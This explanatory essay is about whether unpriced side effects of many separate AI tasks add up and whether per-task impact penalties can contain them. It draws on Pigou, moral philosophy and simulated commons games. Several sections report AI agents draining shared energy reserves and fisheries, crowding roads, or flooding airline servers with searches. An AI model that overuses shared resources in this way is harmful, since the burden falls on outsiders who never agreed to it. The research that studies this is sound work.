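# Unpriced side effects of many separate AI tasks: whether they add up, and whether per-task impact penalties can contain them

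## What is an unpriced externality of an AI task?

An AI system that does a job for one person usually affects other people slightly. For example, it puts load on servers that its user does not own, or adds to the documents that a court clerk has to read. When such an effect burdens other people and nobody charges the user or the system for it, the burden is an unpriced externality. The burden from one task is normally too small to notice, but AI systems carry out similar tasks in enormous numbers, and the combined burden may be large.

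Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to find the lowest fare from Munich to San Francisco, and the assistant queries a hundred websites. Each site spends only a fraction of a cent computing its answer. If ten million travellers give their assistants similar instructions on the same day, each site has to compute ten million extra answers, most of them for people who will buy their ticket elsewhere or not at all.

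At least one traveller has already gone well beyond a hundred queries. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* (2026) describes how Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance-technology company, used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to search the website of the airline Etihad for a single ticket. The agent pulled 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range and every stopover on four routes. A trip planned by hand might take ten or twenty searches. Shankar described himself as "just a user who outsourced a job to AI", which seems fair, since nothing in the job concerned Etihad's computing bill.

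Burke explains in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture* that airlines must compute many fare searches afresh, at their own expense. A news site can serve every reader the same stored article, but a fare depends on the dates, route, customer and seats left, and it keeps changing, so a stored copy soon goes out of date. Burke estimates that the industry handled 100 to 200 searches per ticket sold in 2005 and handles 10,000 to 20,000 now, and reports projections of up to 200,000 as AI agents take over the searching. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because Burke warns against taking them literally and works for OAG, a flight-data company with its own remedy to promote.

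Even rough figures show how small costs per search add up. OAG's chief executive told PhocusWire, a travel-technology news site, that nobody wants to spend $200 on answering searches to sell a $100 ticket. At 200,000 searches per ticket, a cost of one tenth of a cent per search would come to $200.

### Private and social cost

A task specification is the goal, limits and penalties set for one AI system on one job. A side effect is a change in the world that the specification does not mention, such as the load on Etihad's servers. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. It is unpriced if whoever causes it pays no money for it and the task's objective includes no penalty for it.

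Side effects and externalities overlap but are not the same. An assistant that fills up its user's hard disk causes a side effect but not an externality, because the harm falls on the user. If a user tells an assistant to hold tables at twenty restaurants until the evening, diners who find those restaurants full suffer an externality that results from the instruction itself rather than from a side effect.

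The idea of an externality is older than the word. In a history of the concept, Medema (2020) credits the economist A. C. Pigou with giving it a secure place in economics through books published in 1912 and 1920. Pigou described a gap between private and social "net product". The private net product of an extra unit of resources is what it yields to the person who invests it, while the social net product is what it yields to everyone, minus any harm to others. Self-interest tends to move resources around until the last unit earns the same private return in every use. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou argued that this makes the national income as large as possible only where the private and social net products are equal.

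Suppose that another thousand searches would find a more convenient connection, worth $5 to the traveller, and would cost various airlines $8 in computing. The private product of the extra searching is $5, but its social product is minus $3, because the airlines' cost also counts. Travellers will run the searches anyway, without being careless or malicious, because they pay none of the $8.

Pigou traced the gap to cases where one person, while providing a paid service to another, incidentally helps or harms outsiders who cannot practicably be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. His examples of harm include factory smoke, a neighbour's rabbits, and motor cars that wear out the surface of the roads. A tenant who neglects the landlord's soil is a different case, because landlord and tenant can rewrite their contract. The people harmed by the smoke or the road wear are not parties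 to any contract, so they have no such remedy. In the flight search, likewise, the traveller and the company that supplies the assistant could improve their agreement in many ways without reducing the airline's bill.

An externality can persist after it is priced. Britain in Pigou's day taxed petrol and licensed motor cars, and spent the proceeds on the roads. Cars still damaged the roads, but drivers now paid something towards the damage, though Pigou thought the arrangement "very incomplete". The complaint about ten million flight searches is that their side effects are unpriced, so the people who order them have no reason to ask whether the last million were worth running.

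Airlines have more control over automated searches than a householder has over smoke from a nearby factory, because they opened their websites to the public and can limit or block automated visitors. They also left searching free for decades because it suited them, so the missing price is partly their own doing. The consultant Steve Clagg writes in Business Travel News that looking was free because booking paid for it, which worked as long as people got tired of looking. The cost of an agent's searches is, for now, "on nobody's invoice". The searches can also affect people who never agreed to bear the consequences. Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* notes that too many requests can slow down responses, and other customers then have to wait.

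Clagg also reports a better objection from engineers, who see the flood of searches as a design failure. They argue that a well-built agent would compare ten thousand options internally, at trivial cost, and contact airlines only to check the best five. Clagg accepts that this would work but doubts that the industry will choose to do it soon. Pigou's analysis suggests one reason why. The developer pays to build such an agent, but the airlines get most of the savings. As long as searches are free, a wasteful agent that finds the same fare is just as good for the user.

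### Harms that only move money

Some costs to outsiders are not losses to society. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a column on the website Libertarianism.org, gives two examples. When pollution settles on a winery's grapes, the winemaker gets less wine from the same vines and work. Economists call this damage a technological (or technical) externality. When a Burger King opens near a McDonald's, the McDonald's earns less, but it can make as many burgers as before. Its lost sales are a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches outsiders only through prices and trade.

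Pecuniary effects differ because one party gains what another loses. Suppose many assistants compete for the same few airline seats and push the fare up by $10. A later traveller who still buys pays $10 more, and the airline receives $10 more. The traveller has a real grievance, but no resources have been wasted. Pigou made the same argument about inventions that lower prices. Customers gain what the old producers lose, so the producers' loss should not be counted as a social cost of the invention. He was criticising some town councils for holding back electric lighting to protect the earnings of their gasworks.

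Economists often say that pecuniary externalities are not market failures, as Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis do in writing on technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. That conclusion is about total gains and losses, so a transfer from poor travellers to a rich airline may still be unfair. The conclusion also depends on competition. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) mentions pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. At such prices, some buyers who would have covered the cost of the product go without it, which is a loss on top of the money transferred.

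Real cases can be harder to sort than the burger example. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count higher electricity bills near data centres among the externalities of AI. If a bill rises only because more buyers are competing for the same power, the increase is pecuniary, a transfer from residents to generating companies. But Faivre and Cen also describe utilities building new lines and plant to serve data centres, sometimes for demand that never arrives, and regulators may let them spread the expense over all customers. The data centres' owners then don't fully pay for the steel and labour used. That part of the increase is a real social cost, as are the interruptions to water supply that some nearby communities report. A single figure for "higher bills" therefore combines transfers with social costs, and only the social costs belong in a sum of external harms.

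If AI systems translate cheaply and translators' fees fall, the translators' loss is largely their clients' gain. Faivre and Cen say that replacing labour is not in itself an externality, though they think its wider consequences, such as the strain on public budgets, may be externalities.

The distinction applies to the traveller's side of the flight search too. Finding an empty seat on a better connection creates value, while finding the same seat for $40 less mostly moves $40 from the airline to the traveller. The traveller will value both equally and search equally hard for both, but the computing is a real cost in either case. So the social return on all this searching may be lower than travellers' reported savings suggest.

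### Bounded commands and sovereigns

Writers on AI safety came to side effects from a different direction, because they worried mainly about a single very powerful system. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms that such a system might take. A "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" acts on its own judgement in pursuit of aims that may be very long-range. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought that the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one and that their order of safety was less obvious than it may seem.

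Many people have nonetheless found the bounded design attractive because a system with a limited job stops when the job is done, whereas a sovereign with slightly wrong aims could pursue them everywhere and indefinitely. In *Limited AGI*, a note on artificial general intelligence, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) added that a system with limited tasks may need only limited material and cognitive powers. He cautioned that designers would have to stop the system from acquiring extra power, which is useful for almost any goal. A common proposal for keeping such a system within bounds is an impact penalty, a term subtracted from its objective in proportion to how much it changes the world.

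Suppose bounded tasks work as intended, so that each system does its job and no single job does more than a tiny amount of harm, ε. Total harm from N jobs is then at most N × ε, which could still be large when N is a hundred million. Even this bound follows only if a job does no more harm alongside other jobs than it does alone. The case for bounded tasks covers each task separately, so it doesn't show that total harm is small.

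Having an AI wait for commands does not limit its total side effects either. People used to stop searching when they lost patience, but a search no longer has to depend on a person's patience. Burke gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to watch for a deal under €600. Even with this single modest command, of the kind a genie might receive, the agent can keep searching day and night until it finds a deal. The load on other people's computers has no limit unless somebody writes one into the specification.

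Trivedi and colleagues describe a related case, an imagined evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation systems place phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, which leaves empty tables in restaurants that are officially full. Each system does well by its own objective, but the evening goes badly because of effects that "no single entity's objective accounts for". This is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. It also depends on the systems reacting to one another, whereas the flight search example requires only many people who each want something reasonable.

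It remains unclear whether the effects that task specifications leave out add up, and whether a penalty inside each task can deal with those that do. Spare capacity may absorb some effects, and others may cancel out or grow faster than the number of tasks. Pigou doubted that "a combination of separate treatments of the parts" could produce good towns, and wanted an authority with a view of the whole. An impact penalty is a separate treatment of a part. For it to work as a price, the person who writes it would have to know how much harm one more task does to everyone else, which may depend on how many other tasks are running.

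## When do many small side effects add up to a large harm?

Suppose a million people each give an AI system the same task. Each finished task is worth $0.80 to its user and puts one unit of load on a resource they all share. A total load of L causes L²/1,000,000 dollars of total damage to the people who rely on the resource. This formula is a damage function, which gives the total harm for each level of total load. The numbers are illustrative, but congestion can work roughly this way because each newcomer slows down everyone already there.

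One task running alone does 1²/1,000,000 = 0.000001 of damage and produces 0.8 of value, so anyone who checked it by itself would approve it. But a million tasks do 1,000,000²/1,000,000 = 1,000,000 of damage and produce only 800,000 of value, a net loss of 200,000. The average damage is then 1 per task, a million times the damage from one task running alone.

The marginal damage is the extra harm from one more task, given how many are already running. The nth task raises the damage from (n − 1)²/1,000,000 to n²/1,000,000, an increase of (2n − 1)/1,000,000. This increase is 0.799999 for the 400,000th task, 0.800001 for the next one and almost 2 for the millionth. Each task produces 0.8 of value, so every task after the 400,000th does more harm than it is worth. Running exactly 400,000 tasks produces 320,000 of value and 160,000 of damage, a net gain of 160,000. At 800,000 tasks the net gain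 is zero.

All the tasks are identical, so the last 600,000 are no more to blame than the rest. Once a million are running, withdrawing any one of them would reduce the total harm by about 2. But if the damage falls equally on all million users, each bears only about 0.000002 of the harm from their own task, so they have little reason to withdraw it. Everyone therefore gains 0.8, loses 1 to the combined damage, and ends up 0.2 worse off than if nobody had run anything. If only 400,000 tasks ran, the people running them would each come out 0.64 ahead, while the other 600,000 people would each lose 0.16. Taking turns or paying a charge could fix this, but somebody would first have to know the total.

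In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this kind of result the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Kahn imagines a hundred consumers whose separate choices lead to a large change in the market. Kahn points out that the same hundred people might have voted against that change if asked. The million users are in the same position. Each would choose to run their own task but would object to everyone running theirs, and they only ever get to decide about their own. Kahn's own example was the end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Residents wanted a train for days of bad weather, but they didn't buy enough tickets on other days to keep it running.

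### Four shapes of damage

Other damage functions can produce the same total damage but require a different response. In every row of the table below, a million tasks do 1,000,000 of damage, so the average is 1 per task and the net loss is 200,000.

| Damage at total load L | Damage from the first task | Damage avoided if one task in a million withdraws | Best number of tasks to run |
|---|---|---|---|
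| Proportional: L | 1 | 1 | None |
| Rising: L²/1,000,000 | 0.000001 | About 2 | 400,000 |
| Levelling off: 1,000 × √L | 1,000 | 0.5 | None |
| Threshold: zero up to 900,000, then 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 |

Proportional damage is the easy case because each task does the same harm however many others are running, so a developer can learn the harm of every task by measuring one on a quiet network. If the harm were 0.5 per task instead of 1, all one million tasks would be worth running, and the total damage of 500,000 would be large but justified.

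When damage levels off as tasks accumulate, stopping one task can make things worse even though stopping all of them would make things better. The first few drones over a quiet valley may spoil most of the quiet, and later ones add little. With a million tasks running, a user who withdraws avoids 0.5 of damage but gives up 0.8 of value, while stopping every task would improve the net result by 200,000. Reducing the number of tasks improves the net result only if fewer than 62,500 remain.

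With the threshold, one user who withdraws prevents none of the damage, because the remaining 999,999 tasks are still far too many. If 100,000 users withdrew together, they would prevent all of it and leave a net gain of 720,000. Inspecting any single task would not reveal this.

Real resources probably combine these shapes. A server with spare capacity may handle extra requests with almost no ill effect, then slow down more and more as it fills, and finally fail. A test at low load would give little warning of the slowdown or the failure.

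### Resources that recover

The total load from all tasks can also mislead, because many resources renew themselves, and harm then depends on how fast the tasks use a resource compared with how fast it renews. Suppose the million tasks run every day, and each draws one unit from a reservoir that holds 10 million units and refills by 900,000 a day. The reservoir loses 100,000 units a day and runs dry after 100 days, when the tasks have used 100 million units. At 900,000 tasks a day it would never run dry, even though the tasks would use about 328 million units in a year.

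A reserve also hides the problem while it lasts, since users on the hundredth day get their water just as users on the first day did. But with a reserve, a single withdrawal has some effect, because each canceled task leaves one more unit in the reservoir, which then runs dry a little under a second later.

Living stocks such as fish are more fragile than a reservoir, which refills from the rain however low it gets. Fish breed from the fish that are left, so overfishing reduces future breeding as well as the current stock. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, describes a village that fishes a small lake. The fish can replace themselves indefinitely if each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, but if several dozen fishers each take one extra fish, the population crashes.

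Other resources renew constantly, but their unused capacity can't be saved. A server that sits idle at night has no extra capacity the next morning, and the same is true of a clerk's working hours. The total damage therefore depends heavily on when the tasks run. If the resource recovers fully every hour and damage follows the same rising function as before, a million tasks spread evenly over ten hours do 10,000 of damage in each hour, or 100,000 altogether. If they all start in the same hour, they do 1,000,000.

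### Errors that cancel and biases that don't

The more similarly AI systems choose, the more their tasks bunch together, and the more their mistakes do too. Suppose a million household assistants each forecast how much electricity their home will need, and each is wrong by 1 unit, as likely too high as too low. The supplier sees only the total. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by about √1,000,000, or 1,000 units. If instead every assistant forecasts 1 unit too much, no errors cancel, and the supplier prepares for a million more units than the homes need.

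Even a weak tendency to err in the same direction removes most of the protection that comes from independent errors cancelling out. For N errors of typical size 1, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the typical size of the sum is the square root of N + N(N − 1)ρ. With a million errors and a correlation of only 0.01, the sum is typically about 100,000, compared with 1,000 if the errors were independent. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by comparing any two assistants.

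Copies of one AI model have the same training and may share the same biases. If they do, the choices of a million copies are closer to one decision repeated a million times than to a million separate decisions. People share biases too, but they don't usually share all of their schooling and memories.

Even independent errors cancel only if they go in both directions. Every flight search adds load to an airline's computers, so the load from many searches adds up. Cancellation also helps only when the total is what matters. If a million assistants each misjudge a different job applicant at random, the average score may be right, but some applicants will still lose jobs because of the errors.

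### Is a negligible contribution wrong?

A user in the million-task example might admit that the total is harmful but say that their own task made no noticeable difference. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is a valid excuse.

The modern argument began with a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells its main example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling some guilt, they notice that each lunch consists of a hundred beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit has done anyone noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before. Glover concluded that contributions too small to notice should count as fractions of a noticeable harm rather than as zero. He called this the Principle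 of Divisibility, according to Pomona College's teaching notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019). Under this principle, each bandit's hundred beans count as one stolen lunch.

Dividing the total equally works for the bandits because every bean counts equally. In the million-task example, it would assign each task a damage of 1, although withdrawing a task prevents about 2 when damage is rising and nothing past the threshold. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stand on the platform and share the credit equally, each appears to have saved twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the fifth person's presence saved nobody, and the ten people elsewhere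 died because the fifth person did not go to them.

Parfit counted this sharing of credit as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". The other four were considering only the effects of single acts, and ignoring very small chances, very small effects on large numbers of people, and effects that nobody can perceive. In his example, a commuter who drives in heavy traffic instead of taking the bus saves some time but might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. No one would complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour of other people's time, and when most commuters ignore such small delays, everyone is late.

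The threshold case was harder for Parfit. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shooter caused the death if causing it means that the victim would otherwise have lived. Parfit's answer in 1984 was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He later changed his mind. His unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what groups do, because individuals make the decisions and each should act on what they have reason to believe about everyone else. If there is some chance that enough others will hold back, holding back may do good. If there is no chance, and holding back has a downside, it only makes the outcome slightly worse.

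The draft also suggests taking scattered harm seriously by imagining that it all falls on one person. The driver would picture making a single stranger wait half an hour. A user who adds a task to 999,999 others, under rising damage, would picture taking 2 from one person to gain 0.8. Parfit thought it equally bad to scatter a harm or to inflict all of it on one person, though he allowed that someone who does the latter may show a worse character and deserve more blame.

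### The chance of being the one that matters

Kagan's paper explains how the appeal to individual belief applies to thresholds. If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold, most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one extra chicken.

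The same calculation works for the threshold at 900,000. Suppose a user knows only that between 800,000 and 999,999 other tasks will run, and that every number in that range is equally likely. In exactly one of these 200,000 cases, the user's task pushes the total over the threshold and causes 1,000,000 of damage. The expected harm is 1,000,000/200,000 = 5, more than six times what the task is worth. So the user shouldn't run it, even though it almost certainly won't be the task that causes the damage.

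Kagan accepted that the argument fails when people know the total. A customer who has learned that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day can buy one more without causing another order. He also went further than many would, denying that a series of steps can lead from no pain to agony without a single step that the victim could notice. He argued that if the victim says "no pain" at the start and "pain" at the end, the answer must change somewhere. Parfit disagreed, believing that pain could become slightly worse without the sufferer noticing. The disagreement matters little for most side effects of AI tasks, because seconds of delay and cents of computing are real losses whether or not anyone notices them.

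The philosopher Mark Budolfson raises a more practical objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018), arguing that people often know a good deal about where the thresholds lie. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Sales are so reliably below that threshold that buying one shirt has almost no chance of triggering the larger print run, so the expected effect is close to zero instead of close to one shirt. Budolfson thinks that waste and spare stock create similar buffers throughout real supply chains, so one can't assume that the expected effect of a single purchase equals the average effect per purchase.

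Budolfson is right about the logic. In the threshold example, the expected harm from one more task is zero if the user knows that at least 950,000 others will run, or that no more than 500,000 will. But a buffer that prevents harm from one more task may also prevent harm from many more. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues against him that the best reasons for thinking an individual needn't bother are often equally good reasons for thinking the whole group needn't. Adding 400,000 tasks to 500,000, for example, does no collective harm.

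Budolfson's factual claim, that buffers in real markets absorb nearly all individual effects, has held up less well. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, start from an economic estimate that buying a million more chickens leads farms to raise about 760,000 more. If each sale had only a tiny chance of influencing the farms, a million scattered sales should have a tiny effect too. Consumers also don't know total sales precisely enough to tell that they are far from a threshold. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell model that uncertainty as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 million birds, and calculate that buying one chicken leads farms to raise at least 0.68 more in expectation. They grant that cases like the T-shirt printer are possible, but only where people have unusually exact information about everyone else.

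This seems the better account of ordinary markets, though it may not apply to every resource that AI tasks use. An operator who can see a server's load may know how far it is from failing. One task may also make no difference for a reason unrelated to size. Venkatesh, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, distinguishes this from having a tiny effect. For example, if an assistant gives up its place on a crowded server and another takes it at once, the load stays the same.

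The excuse is weaker for developers than for users. A default setting in a popular assistant can alter hundreds of thousands of tasks at once, which is enough to cross the threshold in either direction.

### Cumulative impact in environmental law

Environmental law has dealt with the same problem. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued rules that required agencies to consider a project's "cumulative impact", meaning its effect when added to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. The council recognised that individually minor actions could be significant together.

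The council dropped the definition in 2020 and, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, restored it in 2022. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then withdrew all the rules, effective April 2025. New guidance directed agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable effects" whether or not they are labeled cumulative. This may reduce how much agencies examine climate effects, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Trump Administration Rescinds CEQ's NEPA Regulations and Issues Guidance to Agencies*. ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026) reports that the withdrawal became final in January 2026 and that the Act itself still applies, with each agency now writing its own procedures. In May 2025, the Supreme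 Court also narrowed the range of effects that reviews must cover.

A cumulative review would correct the most obvious error in the million-task example. In the rising-damage case, a reviewer who considers one task alone finds 0.000001 of harm, while one who considers it alongside the other 999,999 finds that it adds almost 2. But the reviewer must also ask whether the total is already too high. Past the threshold, one more task adds no harm, so a reviewer who looked only at the added harm would approve every further task even though the damage already stood at 1,000,000. Agencies can do such a review for each dam or motorway, but even a few minutes of review would outweigh the 0.8 that a task is worth, so a review would have to cover a whole class of tasks at once.

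## Do AI agents with separate tasks overuse a shared resource?

The million-task example assumes that everybody runs their task whatever the total. But an AI agent that sees a shared resource running low might hold back without being told to. Researchers test this with small simulated games in which several copies of a language model draw on a common-pool resource, meaning a limited resource that is hard to keep anyone from using.

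### Four households and one reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four AI agents each manage the electricity of one household. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare each day and needs 10 kWh each night. Its agent can save the daytime surplus in a private battery or put some of it into a reserve that all four households share. At night the agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The battery covers as much of the rest as it can, and the agent may then request energy from the reserve. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid at a high price.

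Each agent's only objective is to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others have taken. Their instructions explain that the reserve is shared and that drawing it down heavily will lower its future capacity for everyone, "including you", which is more warning than most task specifications give. Unlike a traveller's assistant, which has no stake in an airline's computing bill, the agents also have a stake in the outcome, because their own households will need the reserve later.

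The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills every day at a rate that depends on how full it is. At level S and capacity K, it gains r × S × (1 − S/K), where r is a regeneration rate that the researchers set. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. Heavy use also reduces the capacity, much as it ages a battery.

After using their own surplus, the four households together still need 11 kWh a night. The demand-to-renewal ratio is this 11 kWh divided by the most the reserve can regain in a day. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can regain up to 13.75 kWh a day, which is more than the households need. At 1.2, it can regain only 9.17 kWh, so it will eventually run out if the agents keep drawing the full 11 kWh.

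Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the regeneration rate and started every run with the reserve half full. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of the same model in each run and ten runs per model at each ratio. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know how long it would last. The table gives the average gap below the sustaining level, which is half full, where the reserve refills fastest. A gap of 0.5 means that the reserve's level at the end of each night, averaged over the run, was half the sustaining level.

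| Demand-to-renewal ratio | Largest daily renewal (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The reserve held steady as long as it could replenish what the households needed, and it shrank in every model when it could not. At a ratio of 1.2, it effectively ran out in 29 of the 30 runs, usually between the 14th and 20th rounds. The households then had to buy from the grid, and over 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

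This was avoidable because the shortage at a ratio of 1.2 was only about 2 kWh a night, and each household could have covered its share by switching off about 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it could do without. When the researchers made the reserve refill faster but raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2, the gaps were even larger, between 0.63 and 0.72, so slow renewal was not the main problem.

Raising the models' reasoning effort at a ratio of 1.2 helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even Gemini's reserve fell below the sustaining level at some point in its average run.

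### Self-interest and short-sightedness

An externality might explain all this, since each household gets the whole benefit of the energy it draws but bears only part of the later shortage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this by calculating what ideal decision-makers would do in the same game. They scored each round by the energy a household had to buy from the grid plus half of what it switched off, so lower scores were better. A discount factor sets how much later rounds count. At 0.95, a kilowatt-hour bought ten rounds from now counts about 60% as much as one bought today, and at 0.90, about 35%.

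In one calculation, a planner chooses a single policy for all four households to minimise their combined losses. In the other, called open access, each household chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. The planner sustains the reserve at every ratio in the table, whichever discount factor is used. Under open access, the households also sustain it when the discount factor is 0.95. At 0.90 they drain it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two scarce ratios, which is almost exactly what the Grok agents did.

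So the reserve runs out when decision-makers are both selfish and short-sighted, but not when they are just one of these. An impatient planner keeps it going because the planner counts everybody's losses, and patient selfish households keep it going because each will need it later. The AI agents' results look like the combination of selfishness and short-sightedness. But the researchers point out that agents that misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate, could produce the same results, so this doesn't prove that the models discount the future. The benchmarks are also approximate, because they cover only policies that contribute, draw and switch off fixed fractions in every round.

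More far-sighted models may look after a shared resource by themselves when it has four users, because each bears about a quarter of any later shortage. But in the million-task example each user bears a millionth of the damage, so even an agent that predicted the damage perfectly would have almost no selfish reason to hold back. Patience probably protects a reserve less and less as the number of users grows, though the energy study did not vary the number of households.

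### Fishing games since 2024

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an earlier set of simulations that tests whether language models can manage a shared resource. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. They choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double every month up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake forever. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

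Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested never sustained a resource for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. The agents also lasted longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. That prompt makes each agent consider the group's total use, which a narrow task specification leaves out.

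Those models are long out of date, and some later results are much better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 agents sustained the resource in every run of a game adapted from GovSim. But GPT-4o had failed in nearly half its runs of the original GovSim, so the details of the game probably matter as much as the age of the model.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) shows more directly what changes when a resource becomes scarce. Each of five agents needs seven fish per round, 35 in total, and drops out of the game if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. Across eight newer models, 52.5% of runs in the standard lake, which can supply 50 fish a round, lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of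 its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 destroyed the fishery within about three rounds in every run.

Rehm then let the lake shrink until it could supply only 32.5 fish a round. Careful groups could have fed everyone by saving during the early rounds, but this happened in only 5% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had been perfect in the standard lake, lost the fishery in every run. In a harsher version, the lake could supply only 28 fish a round, which cannot feed five agents without outside reserves, and only a fifth of runs reached the last round with any agents left. As in the energy game, agents that coped when there was enough for everyone usually failed when there wasn't.

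The failures no longer come from single agents taking conspicuously large amounts. GovSim's original measure of overuse counts how often one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. In 2024, such catches made up about a third of the total for many models. In Rehm's runs they never exceeded 1.08%, yet the combined catch was above the sustainable level in more than half of the rounds under scarcity. Comparing each agent's catch with the sustainable total would therefore have flagged almost nothing.

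All these fishing agents could talk to one another, which agents working for unrelated users usually can't. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using copies of Qwen3.5-35B. By default, the resource lasted an average of only 26.5% of the twelve rounds. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do before acting raised this to 32.2%. A copy that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest before the resource is gone, and the others reason the same way.

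Survival rose to 85.2% when Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a fair division for the whole group and then take the share that matched its label, from A0 to A4. The agents faced no charges and received no messages, but they were similar enough to arrive at compatible divisions independently. At least part of the failure in the default setup was therefore a coordination problem, which a game without scarcity can show more clearly.

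### Fifty drivers and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents commute every morning by one of two identical roads. A road's travel time is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so everyone's commute takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road.

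The agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Each knew its own road and travel time for the previous five days, and its prompt asked it to consider how other drivers might respond. Ezaki and colleagues varied only the morning traffic broadcast, running each version ten times for 60 rounds:

| Morning broadcast | Typical average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
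| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With no broadcast, nearly all the agents switched roads together every morning, so the jam moved too. With the tip alone, they split almost evenly. When the tip came with one extra sentence of warning, about 96% of them stayed on the same road, because each expected the others to fill the empty one. The jam persisted in longer runs of 100 rounds. Agents that tried the empty road and had a fast trip typically went back to the crowded one the next day.

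Suppose 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other. The trip takes 95.2 minutes on the crowded road, and a driver who switched alone would take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69. The switch would also save the other drivers about 69 minutes in total, since the 46 still on the crowded road would each go slightly faster and the 3 on the other road slightly slower.

This failure differs from the million-task example, where a charge could stop users from adding to a harmful total. Here, drivers would already do much better by taking the empty road. Once they are split evenly, which is the best outcome for the group, nobody can gain by switching. A toll equal to the delay that each driver causes would then be the same on both roads, so it wouldn't affect anyone's choice.

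A toll on the crowded road alone might get the agents to move, but they could easily all move at once. Something similar happened when Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times halfway through a run. Between 86% and 98% of the agents changed roads that day, and the jam reappeared on the other road before slowly easing.
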